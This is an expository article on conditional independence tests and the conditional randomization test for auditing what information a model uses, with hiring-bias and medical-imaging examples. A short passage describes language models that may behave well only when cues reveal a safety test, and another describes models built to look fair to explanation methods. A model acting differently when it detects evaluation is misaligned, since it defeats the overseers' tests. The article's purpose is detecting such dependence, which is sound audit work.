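# Conditional independence tests for auditing what information a model uses

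## The audit question and the statistics it needs

A conditional independence test is a statistical test of whether two quantities are still related once a third is known. Geneticists use these tests to pick out the few genetic variants that are relevant to a disease from thousands of correlated ones. Auditors can use them to find out whether a machine learning model relies on information it should ignore.

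Three letters cover every case. A is the audited information, the thing whose use is in question. R is the response, meaning whatever the model produces: a score, a ranking, an answer, a text or an action. C is the conditioning set, the information that the auditor holds fixed, and it usually consists of what the model may legitimately use. R is conditionally independent of A given C when, for anyone who already knows C, learning A gives no further help in predicting R. In symbols:

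P(R | A, C) = P(R | C)

When the equation fails, the response carries some trace of A that C does not account for.

For a model that scores job applications, A is the applicant's gender, R is the score, and C is the applicant's qualifications and experience together with the post. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five language models judged 60 Japanese résumés under 12 pairs of names that signal gender. All five favoured the women, and removing the name from the prompt eliminated nearly all of the effect. Because the experimenters controlled the résumés, they could hold C fixed by changing only the name. An outside auditor often has only a record of past decisions, which makes the audit harder. In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) have a ranking of people but cannot query the system behind it. They test whether the order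 depends on protected attributes after accounting for the task-relevant ones. In the notation above, their null hypothesis is that A and R are independent given C.

The same question arises when a language model behaves well in a safety evaluation. The developer would like to know whether the good behaviour depends on cues that reveal the test, such as an obviously fictional company name or a conveniently placed file of passwords. Here A is the presence of the cue, R is whether the model carries out a harmful request, and C is the request with the rest of its context. Test prompts may also differ from ordinary traffic in many other ways. If the test requests tend to be more harmful, the model may refuse more often in tests because of the requests rather than the cue.

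A third audit checks whether the model has and uses a dangerous technical fact, such as a particular step in making a toxin. R is the model's answer, A is the fact, and C is general chemistry plus whatever the question gives away. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that the model has the fact if a good student could have reached it by elimination. This case fits the notation less well than the other two because a test needs A to vary, and a fact, unlike gender across applicants, stays the same.

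### Why a raw association misleads

In all of these cases A tends to vary with C, so comparing responses across values of A mixes up their effects. A made-up example of a small company with two departments shows how large the error can be.

| | Men applying | Men hired | Women applying | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Department 2 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
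| Both | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

Within each department, men and women are hired at the same rate. Overall, the men's hiring rate is 18 percentage points higher, because most of them applied to the department that hires a larger share of its applicants. A model that used only the applicant's department would produce this table. If A is gender, R is the hiring decision and C is the department, then R depends on A but is independent of A given C.

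In real data, conditioning on a third variable can even reverse the sign of an association. The textbook example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reports that the six largest departments together admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and one of those four admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men. Women had applied mostly to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

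Pooling can also hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that a single vendor's algorithms had screened for 1,746 positions. US regulators look into a selection process when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Pooled over all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed the standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. (The made-up company has the opposite pattern, with a pooled ratio of 36/54, or 0.67, which fails, and a ratio of exactly 1 in each department.) Position is only one of the variables that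 belong in C. The vendor's algorithms scored applicants on how they played a set of online games, and a gap within a position does not show whether race still mattered among people who had played alike.

Assigning A at random prevents the false alarm but not the cancellation. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned gender across 35,280 generated résumés in 98 occupations. The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women fared worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

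The auditor has to decide what goes into C, a choice that statistics cannot make. If the company in the table had steered women towards department 2, holding the department fixed would hide the treatment they could complain about. Ferrara and colleagues deal with this by running an unconditional test alongside the conditional one. If A and R are dependent unconditionally but independent given C, as in the table, they interpret the influence as indirect, passing through the task-relevant attributes. If A and R are still dependent given C, they interpret it as direct. The second interpretation relies on C being complete, since omitting a legitimate qualification that is more common among men would also leave A and R dependent given C.

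### What a test reports

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis that the auditor tries to rule out, usually that R is independent of A given C. The auditor computes a test statistic from the data and compares it with the values expected if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the position of the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn against reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For example, a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the model uses gender.

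For the pooled figures in the table, the usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. The calculation is correct, but the null hypothesis is that gender and hiring are unconditionally independent, which was already doubtful without a test. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) points out that p-values for unconditional independence are in general invalid as p-values for conditional independence.

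To see how invalid they are, we can compare the test's false alarm rate with its level, which is the rate it is supposed to have. An auditor who works at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and the test is calibrated if this happens no more than 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. If we drew many new samples of 200 applicants from the made-up company, with the same mix of applicants and the same hiring rates, the pooled test would raise an alarm in roughly three out of four, although gender plays no part within any department. With larger samples, false alarms would be even more frequent, because the 18-point gap is real and more data makes it easier to detect.

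Power is the probability that a test detects a real dependence. Suppose department 1 did favour men and hired them at a rate of 60%, against 50% for women. With 80 men and 20 women, the same two-proportion test at the 5% level would detect the difference in about one sample out of eight. A non-significant result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence that no dependence exists, and Wasserstein and Lazar note more generally that a large p-value does not by itself support the null hypothesis. With a large enough sample, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen language models as hiring screeners, with over 24,000 paired job postings for each, and the smallest racial gap to reach significance was 0.37 percentage points. The p-value does not show whether a gap that small matters in hiring.

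When an auditor runs many tests, more than half of the reported findings can be wrong even if every test behaves as it should. Suppose 50 of 1,000 features truly affect the response, and the auditor tests each feature at the 5% level with 80% power. The auditor will find about 40 of the 50, along with 47 or 48 false alarms from the other 950. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all findings reported, and some procedures keep it below a chosen level. When Bommasani and colleagues considered each position in the vendor data separately, 136 (17.6%) of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse failed the regulators' standard. The 10.6% figure above is what remained after they applied a standard correction to hold the FDR at 5%. They add that the uncorrected list may matter just as much to a regulator who investigates one employer at a time.

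### Why plain shuffling fails

To know a statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis, an auditor needs data in which A has no influence on R. An obvious way to get such data is to scramble A. Leo Breiman introduced the best-known version in 2001 to measure a feature's importance. It shuffles the values in one column across the rows, leaves the other columns unchanged, and records how much worse the model's predictions become. The method takes little compute, works with any model and requires no retraining.

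Shuffling a feature also produces people who cannot exist. Shuffling the ages in a pile of résumés, for example, will give some 23-year-old thirty years of management experience. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a medical model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would mean evaluating that model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model still returns a prediction for such cases, but its training data contained nothing like them, so the prediction depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

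Hooker and Mentch measured the distortion from shuffling in a simulation. They generated a response from ten features with fixed coefficients, made the first two features strongly correlated (0.9) and trained several kinds of model on the result. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely more on the two correlated features than on three others with the same coefficient, and often more than on a feature with a larger one. Linear models ranked the features correctly because they extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear. In a simpler simulation, the response depended on only one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature was correlated with it. The forest mostly learned to ignore the irrelevant feature where there were data. But its predictions changed with both features in the regions without data, where one feature was large and the other small, and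 shuffling moves many test points into those regions.

Shuffling can still tell an auditor whether a model's output depends on a feature at all, on any conceivable input. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that an index built on free shuffling is zero exactly when there is no such dependence. But the forest in the last simulation depends on the irrelevant feature mainly in places where no applicant or patient will ever be. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same objection to shuffled data in general, that the model never trained on such combinations of values and is unlikely to receive them in use. This objection seems decisive against shuffling when the audit concerns what a model does with real cases.

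Shuffling has another fault, which would remain even if every shuffled case were plausible. It breaks the link between A and C along with any link between A and R. Watson and Wright (2019) explain in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* that the corresponding null hypothesis is that A is independent of R and C together, so a feature can fail the test merely because it is correlated with other features. If the auditor shuffles gender across all 200 applicants in the table, each department ends up with about 50 men and 50 women. The hiring gap in the shuffled data stays near zero, which makes the real gap of 18 points look extreme and gives the auditor the same false alarm as the pooled comparison.

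The auditor can avoid both faults by drawing the new value of A from its distribution among cases with the same C. An applicant to department 1 is redrawn as a man with probability 80%, an applicant to department 2 with probability 20%, and a new age has to fit the applicant's work history. Data redrawn this way would still show a gap of around 18 points, so the observed gap is no cause for alarm. The two main methods for these audits, the conditional randomization test and knockoffs, both build their comparisons from such replacements. Both therefore require the distribution of A given everything else, and Borgonovo and colleagues warn that knockoffs can also fall outside the range of real data when the assumptions about that distribution are wrong.

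### Why an auditor wants a stated false alarm rate

Auditors already have simpler tools. They can compare a model's accuracy with and without a feature, or between groups. They can also compute an importance score for each feature, or draw a saliency map, which colours the parts of an input that the output is most sensitive to. These tools return a number or a picture for every feature, including features the model does not use, and none comes with a rule for how large the number must be to show that the model uses the feature. If accuracy drops from 81% to 80% when gender is removed, the model may rely on gender, or the drop may be due to chance in the test sample. Candès and colleagues observed in 2016 that outside the standard regression models there are measures of feature importance, "but no p-values".

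Ferrara and colleagues' method gives a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly a ranking still depends on protected attributes after conditioning. They found that the raw score varies so much with the size and spread of the data that scores from different datasets are not comparable, so they convert it into a p-value.

A vendor can lose a contract or have its model kept off the market because of an audit finding, so it will ask how often the method wrongly flags a model. With a calibrated test at the 5% level, the auditor can answer before seeing any data. Of 200 models that make no use of A beyond what C explains, the test should flag about ten at most. This answer depends on the assumptions behind the p-value, and Wasserstein and Lazar note that a small p-value may be evidence against those assumptions instead of against the null hypothesis.

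## Stating "the model uses this information" as a testable hypothesis

A test's guaranteed false alarm rate applies only to the null hypothesis the auditor tests. The meaning of "R is independent of A given C" depends on what the auditor chooses for R, A and C. Some choices make it a claim about something other than whether the model uses the information. Others make it true of every model or false of almost every model, so the auditor could know the answer without collecting data.

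### Predicting, encoding and using

Three claims about A are easy to confuse. The first is that A predicts the true outcome, such as which applicants turn out to be good at the job. The second is that the model encodes A, meaning that someone could recover A from the model's internal activations. The third is that the model uses A, meaning that its response would change if A did. Auditors who ask whether a model relies on gender are asking about the third claim.

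Much of the statistical literature tests whether a feature helps predict an outcome. When geneticists look for relevant variants, for example, R is the disease itself and there is no model to audit. Watson and Wright's test runs on a trained model, but it also tests whether a feature helps predict the true outcome. It replaces the feature with an artificial copy that carries no extra information about that outcome, and checks whether the model's errors grow. Suppose a hiring model takes ten points off every woman's score, although women and men with the same record do equally well in the job. Redrawing the applicants' genders moves the penalty to different applicants but leaves the average error unchanged. The test's null hypothesis is therefore true even though the model uses gender.

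It is easier to show that a model encodes A than that it uses A, which may be why people confuse the two. The usual tool for showing encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover A from the model's activations. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray. They measured this by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, while the image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar index. They also recovered race from the internal features of a model trained only to detect disease, and concluded that there is a risk that such models use race in their diagnoses.

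Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, accept that the features contain information about race but deny that this shows the model uses it. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features, so information in the features can affect the output only through that sum. For example, suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, its disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race shows up only in x₁ − x₂. If the sum and the difference are independent, a probe can recover race perfectly from the two features even though the disease score contains no information about race.

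*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) treats encoding as more worrying. Disease models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images all encoded demographic attributes such as age, race and sex, and the paper argues that this leads to gaps in performance between groups. Such gaps also have other causes. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to correct for differences between groups in age and disease prevalence, part of the disparity in error rates disappeared. Encoding an attribute makes it possible for a model to use it, and seems a good reason to investigate further, but does not show that the model uses it.

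Researchers who probe language models also hold that reading a property A from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. A probe may detect something merely correlated with A, as word frequency is with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can score well on noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that even when neither happens, later layers may never use the property. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes found properties that the model did not need for its task. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021. They located the direction in activation space from which a probe could read a feature, removed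 it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that a model's output can depend statistically on a concept even when the output layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction that represents the concept. For example, if the output is x₁ and the concept is x₂, the two directions are perpendicular, but the output still depends on the concept whenever x₁ and x₂ are correlated across inputs. Inspecting the geometry therefore can't replace an experiment that tests for dependence. Whether that dependence counts as use is determined by C.

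### When the null hypothesis is empty

Let R now be the score that a model gives to a job application, and A the applicant's gender. There are at least four situations to distinguish.

Suppose the employer strips names and gender fields from the applications before the model reads them, and the auditor conditions on the complete stripped application, C. The score, R, is a function of C, plus random noise if the model samples its output. Once C is fixed, only the noise can vary, and it is unrelated to gender, A. The null hypothesis that R is independent of A given C is therefore true whatever the model does. It holds even if the model inferred gender from a women's football club and a gap for maternity leave, and marked the applicant down for it. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes this arrangement as a chain. Gender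 is correlated with the application, and the application produces the score, so the score can depend on gender even though the model never receives it. Conditioning on the whole application removes that dependence.

The same thing happens in an audit of text. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model's summary of a speech in the German parliament reveals the speaker's gender or party group beyond what the speech itself reveals. They point out that the null hypothesis holds trivially if the model's training data are independent of the speeches and speakers in the test. The null can be false only when the two overlap, for example because the model saw the same speeches in training. An auditor therefore learns nothing about proxies from a non-significant result in such a test.

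Now suppose gender is one of the model's inputs, the model is a neural network, and C consists of all the other inputs. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, object that here the null hypothesis is always false. In a dense network every input feeds into the output, so changing the gender field will change the score, if only from 0.731204 to 0.731205. A test with enough data and precision would reject for every such network, including those whose use of gender could never matter to anyone. (Burns and colleagues replace the hypothesis with one about whether the output is surprisingly large compared with outputs for redrawn inputs.)

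The objection is right about raw scores but overstated as a general rule. If R is the decision to invite everyone who scores above 0.5, a change in the sixth decimal place of the score affects only applicants almost exactly at the threshold, and the null is true or so nearly true that no audit could detect the difference. A decision tree or a sparse linear model can also leave gender out altogether. Sampling the output does not avoid the problem, because a language model's sampling probabilities shift in the same way as a score does. For a dense network, it is more useful to ask how large the effect is, which a p-value alone does not show.

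In a third situation, the model and the auditor both read the full application, so C includes the applicant's name and pronouns and therefore determines A. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, met this problem when they asked how the tone of an email affects the time it takes to get a reply. The text determines whether an email is polite or rude, so the probability of politeness given the text is either 0 or 1. Similarly, if an auditor redraws gender from its distribution given the full application, every redraw returns the applicant's original gender. The redrawn statistics all equal the observed one, and the p-value is 1 for every model. Gui and Veitch avoid the problem by conditioning on less. They train a network to summarise the text in a form that keeps what matters for the outcome and drops what is only a sign of tone.

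Power is already poor when C nearly determines A. If each text reveals the applicant's gender with 99% certainty, a redraw changes the gender of about 20 applicants in 1,000, and only those applicants make the redrawn data differ from the original. The auditor may not notice the problem by reading the material. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and reports that the model encodes sex, age and race beyond human levels. An X-ray that looks neutral to a radiologist may therefore nearly determine A.

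The remaining choice is to include in C only what the model may legitimately use, which leaves out any proxies. The null hypothesis can then be true of some models and false of others, so the test is informative. But a rejection does not show whether the model is unfair. Suppose the auditor records years of experience and finds that, among applicants with the same experience, the model shortlists 60% of the men and 30% of the women. It might be shortlisting everyone with a safety certificate, which 60% of the men and 30% of the women hold. Another employer's model might shortlist everyone who mentions a team sport, with the same percentages. Neither model receives gender as an input, and the test gives the same p-value for both. If the certificate is a fair requirement, only the second employer needs to justify its model, but the auditor cannot tell the two models apart without finding out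 who has the certificate and adding it to C.

Teneggi and Sulam's tests for image classifiers show how much the result depends on that list. The tests condition on about twenty named concepts chosen by the user. In their example, a classifier's output for "dog" may be independent of "stick" once "tail" and "paws" are in C, although dogs and sticks often appear together. Removing "tail" and "paws" from the list makes "stick" important, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

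### Conditioning on A or intervening on it

The definition above is causal, since it says a model uses A if the response would change when A did. A conditional independence test instead compares cases that happen to have different values of A. A long dispute about feature importance concerns this difference.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the point with a simple model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which returns the first of its two inputs. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two are always equal. They measure importance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. They reveal the inputs one at a time, credit each with the resulting change in the average output, and average that credit over all possible orders.

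The average output depends on how we fill in the inputs that are still unknown. We can draw them from their distribution given the known inputs, which is conditioning. Or we can set the known inputs by hand and draw the rest from their ordinary distribution, as if the known ones told us nothing about them, which is intervening. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the averages are:

| Known inputs | Average output when conditioning | Average output when intervening |
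|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, x₂ raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and by nothing if x₁ is already known, so its Shapley value is 1/4. x₁ gets the same value, even though the function ignores x₂. With intervention, x₂ gets zero. Conditioning also gives x₂ credit when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) varies the example so that the two inputs agree only some of the time; if they agree in 90% of cases, the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is 0.2.

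Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervening on features is correct and conditioning on them is a mistake. They distinguish a person's features in the world from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Height and gender are correlated in people, but an engineer can change one input without changing the other. How the algorithm uses each number is a causal question that can't be settled from correlations in the population. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" when features are correlated.

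This problem is narrower for a conditional independence test. The spurious credit for x₂ comes entirely from the row in which x₁ is unknown. If C includes x₁, the null hypothesis that R is independent of x₂ given C is true. More generally, when C contains every other input, the null is true for any feature that the function ignores. The credit appears when C omits an input that the model uses, and an auditor who conditions only on permitted features omits such inputs on purpose. If x₁ is a proxy and x₂ is gender, it is not obvious that x₂ should get zero credit.

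Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the conditional and interventional versions are right for different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version still gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. They note that this property could expose a model that depends on a sensitive feature its developer deliberately excluded, although simpler correlation checks can do that too. The interventional version works better for people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. When they set applicants' features to average values in order of importance, the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than the conditional one. The conditional ranking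 found more of the true causes in a search for the genes behind a simulated drug response, but that search is a question about prediction rather than about the model.

Neither version tracks causes in the world outside the model. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Season affects temperature, so it matters for rentals, but intervening on the model's inputs gives season no credit because it can reveal only direct effects. Conditioning does give season credit. But it gives temperature the same credit when a model predicts hotel bookings from season alone, even though temperature cannot change the season. The paper's method distinguishes the two cases but requires the user to supply a causal diagram.

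The dispute is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditioning in risk management because intervention evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. They add that if a sensitive feature has a perfect stand-in, the credit it gets under conditioning depends on whether the auditor counts the stand-in as a separate feature, so two fairness audits of the same function can give different numbers.

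*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) offers what seems the most workable advice for auditors, which is to intervene for questions about the model and condition for questions about the system in which it operates. Whether the model responds to the gender field is a question about the model, while whether women get lower scores than men with the same qualifications is a question about the system, and its answer should include the effects of proxies. A test with only permitted features in C addresses the question about the system, so a rejection does not prove that the model responds to gender itself.

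### When the auditor can simply run the model

The question about the model often needs no statistical test. If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and the auditor can query it, they can score an application, change only the gender field and score it again. If the score drops from 71 to 64, the model uses gender. The auditor needs statistics only to generalise beyond the applications tested. For example, if the edit leaves the score unchanged for all of 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it would change the score of fewer than about 0.3% of similar applications.

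The edit changes only one input, so a model that ignores the gender field but marks applicants down for maternity leave will pass. The edited application also has to remain plausible. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models in 2020 that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones generated by a popular explanation method, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

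When the model samples its output, a single pair of runs can't show whether it uses a cue, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a language model refuses a request in seven runs out of ten when the prompt contains a cue that it is a test, and in five out of ten when the cue is missing. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.65, so the auditor needs more runs. Comparing the two proportions is still enough. The auditor changed only the cue and kept the rest of the prompt identical, so there is no need to estimate the distribution of A given C. If the developer reveals the probabilities from which the model samples, the auditor can compare those directly instead of repeating runs.

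An auditor who has only a record of past decisions, as Ferrara and colleagues did, cannot change A. The audit therefore depends on a well-chosen C and a good estimate of how A varies with C.

The hardest attributes to audit are those that nobody can edit cleanly, even with unlimited access to the model. A person who rewrites a rude email politely will probably also make it longer and may soften what it asks for. Gui and Veitch divide a text, in theory, into the parts that depend on tone alone, on other things such as the topic, and on both. They define the effect of tone as the effect of changing the first part while keeping the rest fixed, and they estimate it from existing emails because nobody can make that edit by hand. Race in an X-ray is even harder to edit, because no one can produce the X-ray that the same patient would have had as a member of another race. An auditor therefore has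 to compare different patients and decide which of their differences belong in C.

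## The conditional randomization test, step by step

An auditor with only a record of past decisions can work out what that record would look like if gender had made no difference beyond C. Candès and colleagues based the conditional randomization test (CRT) on this idea. The test requires the distribution of A given C, such as the share of women among applicants to each department. It assumes nothing about how the response depends on A or C, so it works even if the response comes from a neural network the auditor doesn't understand.

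### The algorithm

The auditor starts with n cases, each with a value of A, C and R.

1. Choose a statistic T, a single number computed from all the cases that should be large if R depends on A.
2. Compute T on the real data.
3. For every case, draw a new value of A from its distribution given that case's C, without using R. Leave C and R as they are, and compute T again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are K redrawn datasets.
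5. Count the redrawn datasets whose T is at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, report

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

In the made-up company from the first section, department 1 hired 60 people and department 2 hired 30. Of these 90 hires, 36 were women. Suppose the auditor knows from many years of applications that women make up 20% of applicants to department 1 and 80% to department 2. A simple choice of T is the number of men among the 90 hires, which is large when there are few women.

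In a redraw, each of the 60 people hired by department 1 becomes a woman with probability 0.2, and each of the 30 hired by department 2 with probability 0.8. The expected number of women hired is 60 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.8 = 36, which is also the number in the real record. The variance is 60 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.16 = 14.4, so the standard deviation is about 3.8.

Now suppose the departments had hired the same numbers of people but only 26 women, 6 in department 1 and 20 in department 2. The table gives one-sided p-values for both records, from the CRT and from a shuffle of gender across all 200 applicants.

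| How the auditor replaces gender | Expected women among the 90 | Standard deviation | p if 36 were women | p if 26 were women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw given the department (CRT) | 36 | 3.8 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| Shuffle across all applicants | 45 | 3.5 | 0.008 | below 0.0001 |

The CRT raises an alarm only about the company that hired 26 women, while the shuffle flags both.

The p-values in the table are what the auditor would get with a very large number of redraws. With K = 999, about five redraws would contain 26 women or fewer, giving a p-value of about 0.006, but it could easily come out as 0.002 or 0.011 by chance. Counting takes little compute, so the auditor may as well use 100,000 redraws to make the p-value depend much less on the random seed.

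With only two departments, the auditor could also have shuffled gender within each department, without knowing the 20% and 80%. Shuffling stops working once C includes a full work history, because then no two applicants have the same C and there is nobody to swap with.

### Why the false alarm rate holds

Suppose the null hypothesis is true. R then says nothing about A that C does not already say:

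P(A | C, R) = P(A | C)

The right-hand side is the distribution the auditor draws the new values from. Once we fix C and R, the real column of genders and the K redrawn columns are therefore K + 1 independent draws from one distribution. This makes them exchangeable, meaning that someone given them in random order could not tell which was real. The values of T computed from them are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the real T is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values. A p-value of 0.05 or less requires it to be in the top 5%, which happens at most 5% of the time. The formula counts ties against rejection, so ties can only make false alarms rarer.

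The added ones in the formula count the real dataset among the K + 1 datasets. An auditor who left them out with 20 redraws would report b/20, which is 0.05 or less when b is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, this happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. With the added ones, only b = 0 gives a p-value below 0.05, so the false alarm rate is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages make this mistake for ordinary permutation tests. Some return p-values of exactly zero, which are especially dangerous when a correction for multiple testing follows.

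The argument holds for any values of C and R in the record, which is useful in hiring. If department 1 has only 60 places, one applicant's success depends on who else applied, but many standard tests assume that applicants' outcomes are independent. The CRT requires only that the applicants' genders be independent of one another given C and that the distribution of A given C be correct. If that distribution is estimated, errors in it can raise the false alarm rate.

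The proof holds whatever T measures. T can be a count, a regression coefficient or the prediction error of a neural network trained by the auditor to imitate the audited model. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, point out that even an adversary could choose the auditor's model without raising the false alarm rate, although the test might then have no power. A vendor therefore cannot dismiss an alarm by showing that the auditor's model was poor. However, a vendor allowed to choose the statistic could pick one that never raises an alarm.

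The auditor has some freedom to choose T after seeing data. Under the method in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation* (Liu, Katsevich and colleagues, 2020), the auditor can try any number of models of R given C and keep the one that seems best, as long as A plays no part in the choice. Trying ten statistics on the full data and reporting the smallest p-value would break the guarantee.

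### Cutting the cost

The auditor does not need to rerun the audited model after redrawing gender, because R stays fixed. The CRT takes a lot of computation when calculating T requires fitting a model. Candès and colleagues gave the example of the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. With the lasso, the auditor predicts R from A and C, uses the size of A's coefficient as T, and repeats the fit for every redraw.

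That is usually feasible for one attribute. *Conditional Randomization Rank Test* (2021) found that a faster variant of the CRT performed about equally well with between 100 and 50,000 redraws. Testing many features is much harder, because a p-value may have to be as small as α/m to remain significant after correcting for m tests at level α, and a p-value that small requires at least m/α redraws. An auditor testing 1,000 features at the 5% level would need 20,000 redraws for each, or 20 million model fits in total.

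Tansey and colleagues' holdout randomization test requires only one fit. The auditor trains a model on part of the data to predict R and measures its error on the rest. They then replace A in the held-out part with redrawn values and measure the error again. If the error is nearly always larger after a redraw, A was helping to predict R. Predicting is much faster than training, so thousands of redraws are feasible.

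Holding out data reduces the test's power, because the cases used for training cannot be used for testing. A cross-validated version rotates the held-out part so that every case gets tested. Its error rate stayed within the stated limit in simulations, but Tansey and colleagues could not prove that it always does. Power also depends on the type of model. Random forests had low power in Tansey and colleagues' simulations, probably because a redrawn value is often close to the original and falls on the same side of every split in the trees, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

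Liu and colleagues keep all the cases and leave out A instead. Their method, distillation, fits a model of R from C once and subtracts its predictions. It also subtracts from A its expected value given C. T measures how strongly the two remainders are related, for example

T = | Σ (R − predicted R) × (A − expected A) |

where the sum runs over all cases. Only A changes between redraws, so the expensive model of R is never refitted.

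In the company that hired 26 women, distillation amounts to comparing the number of women hired with the number predicted from the departments' hiring rates. With 20 women applying to a department that hires 60% of applicants and 80 to one that hires 30%, the prediction is 36, so the company hired ten fewer women than predicted. The simple count doesn't adjust for the number of female applicants in each redraw. A redraw with few female applicants will also have few women among those hired. Comparing with the prediction removes this source of noise and halves the variance, from 14.4 to 7.2. On the same data, the one-sided p-value falls from 0.005 to about 0.0002, and the test keeps the same guarantee.

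In simulations with 300 cases and 300 features, distillation needed about 500 times less computation than the original CRT, and neither was consistently more powerful. Distillation's power was up to about 50 percentage points higher than the holdout test's. Liu and colleagues also searched 164 genes for links to cancer stage in 1,396 breast cancer patients. The original CRT took 443 minutes on average and usually found three genes. The distilled version took less than a minute and usually found five, all of which independent research had linked to cancer. Some of the speed came from a formula that replaces the redraws. That formula is probably unsuitable for auditing gender, since it lost up to 40 percentage points of power when A was binary.

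Distillation can miss interactions. If a model favours men in some occupations and women in others, as in Bot Mutiny's experiment, the products in the sum can cancel. Liu and colleagues address this by letting A interact with the few variables in C that matter most for R. This raised power by up to 25 points when such interactions existed and lowered it slightly when they did not.

Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test*, independently developed nearly the same method, and the two groups later merged their papers. Their version also fits a model without A, then measures how much the fit improves when A is added. It needs one fit per feature, so 1,000 in the example above instead of 20 million. For the lasso, they found that leaving out a feature whose coefficient is zero does not change the fit, so only the features with nonzero coefficients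 need a new fit.

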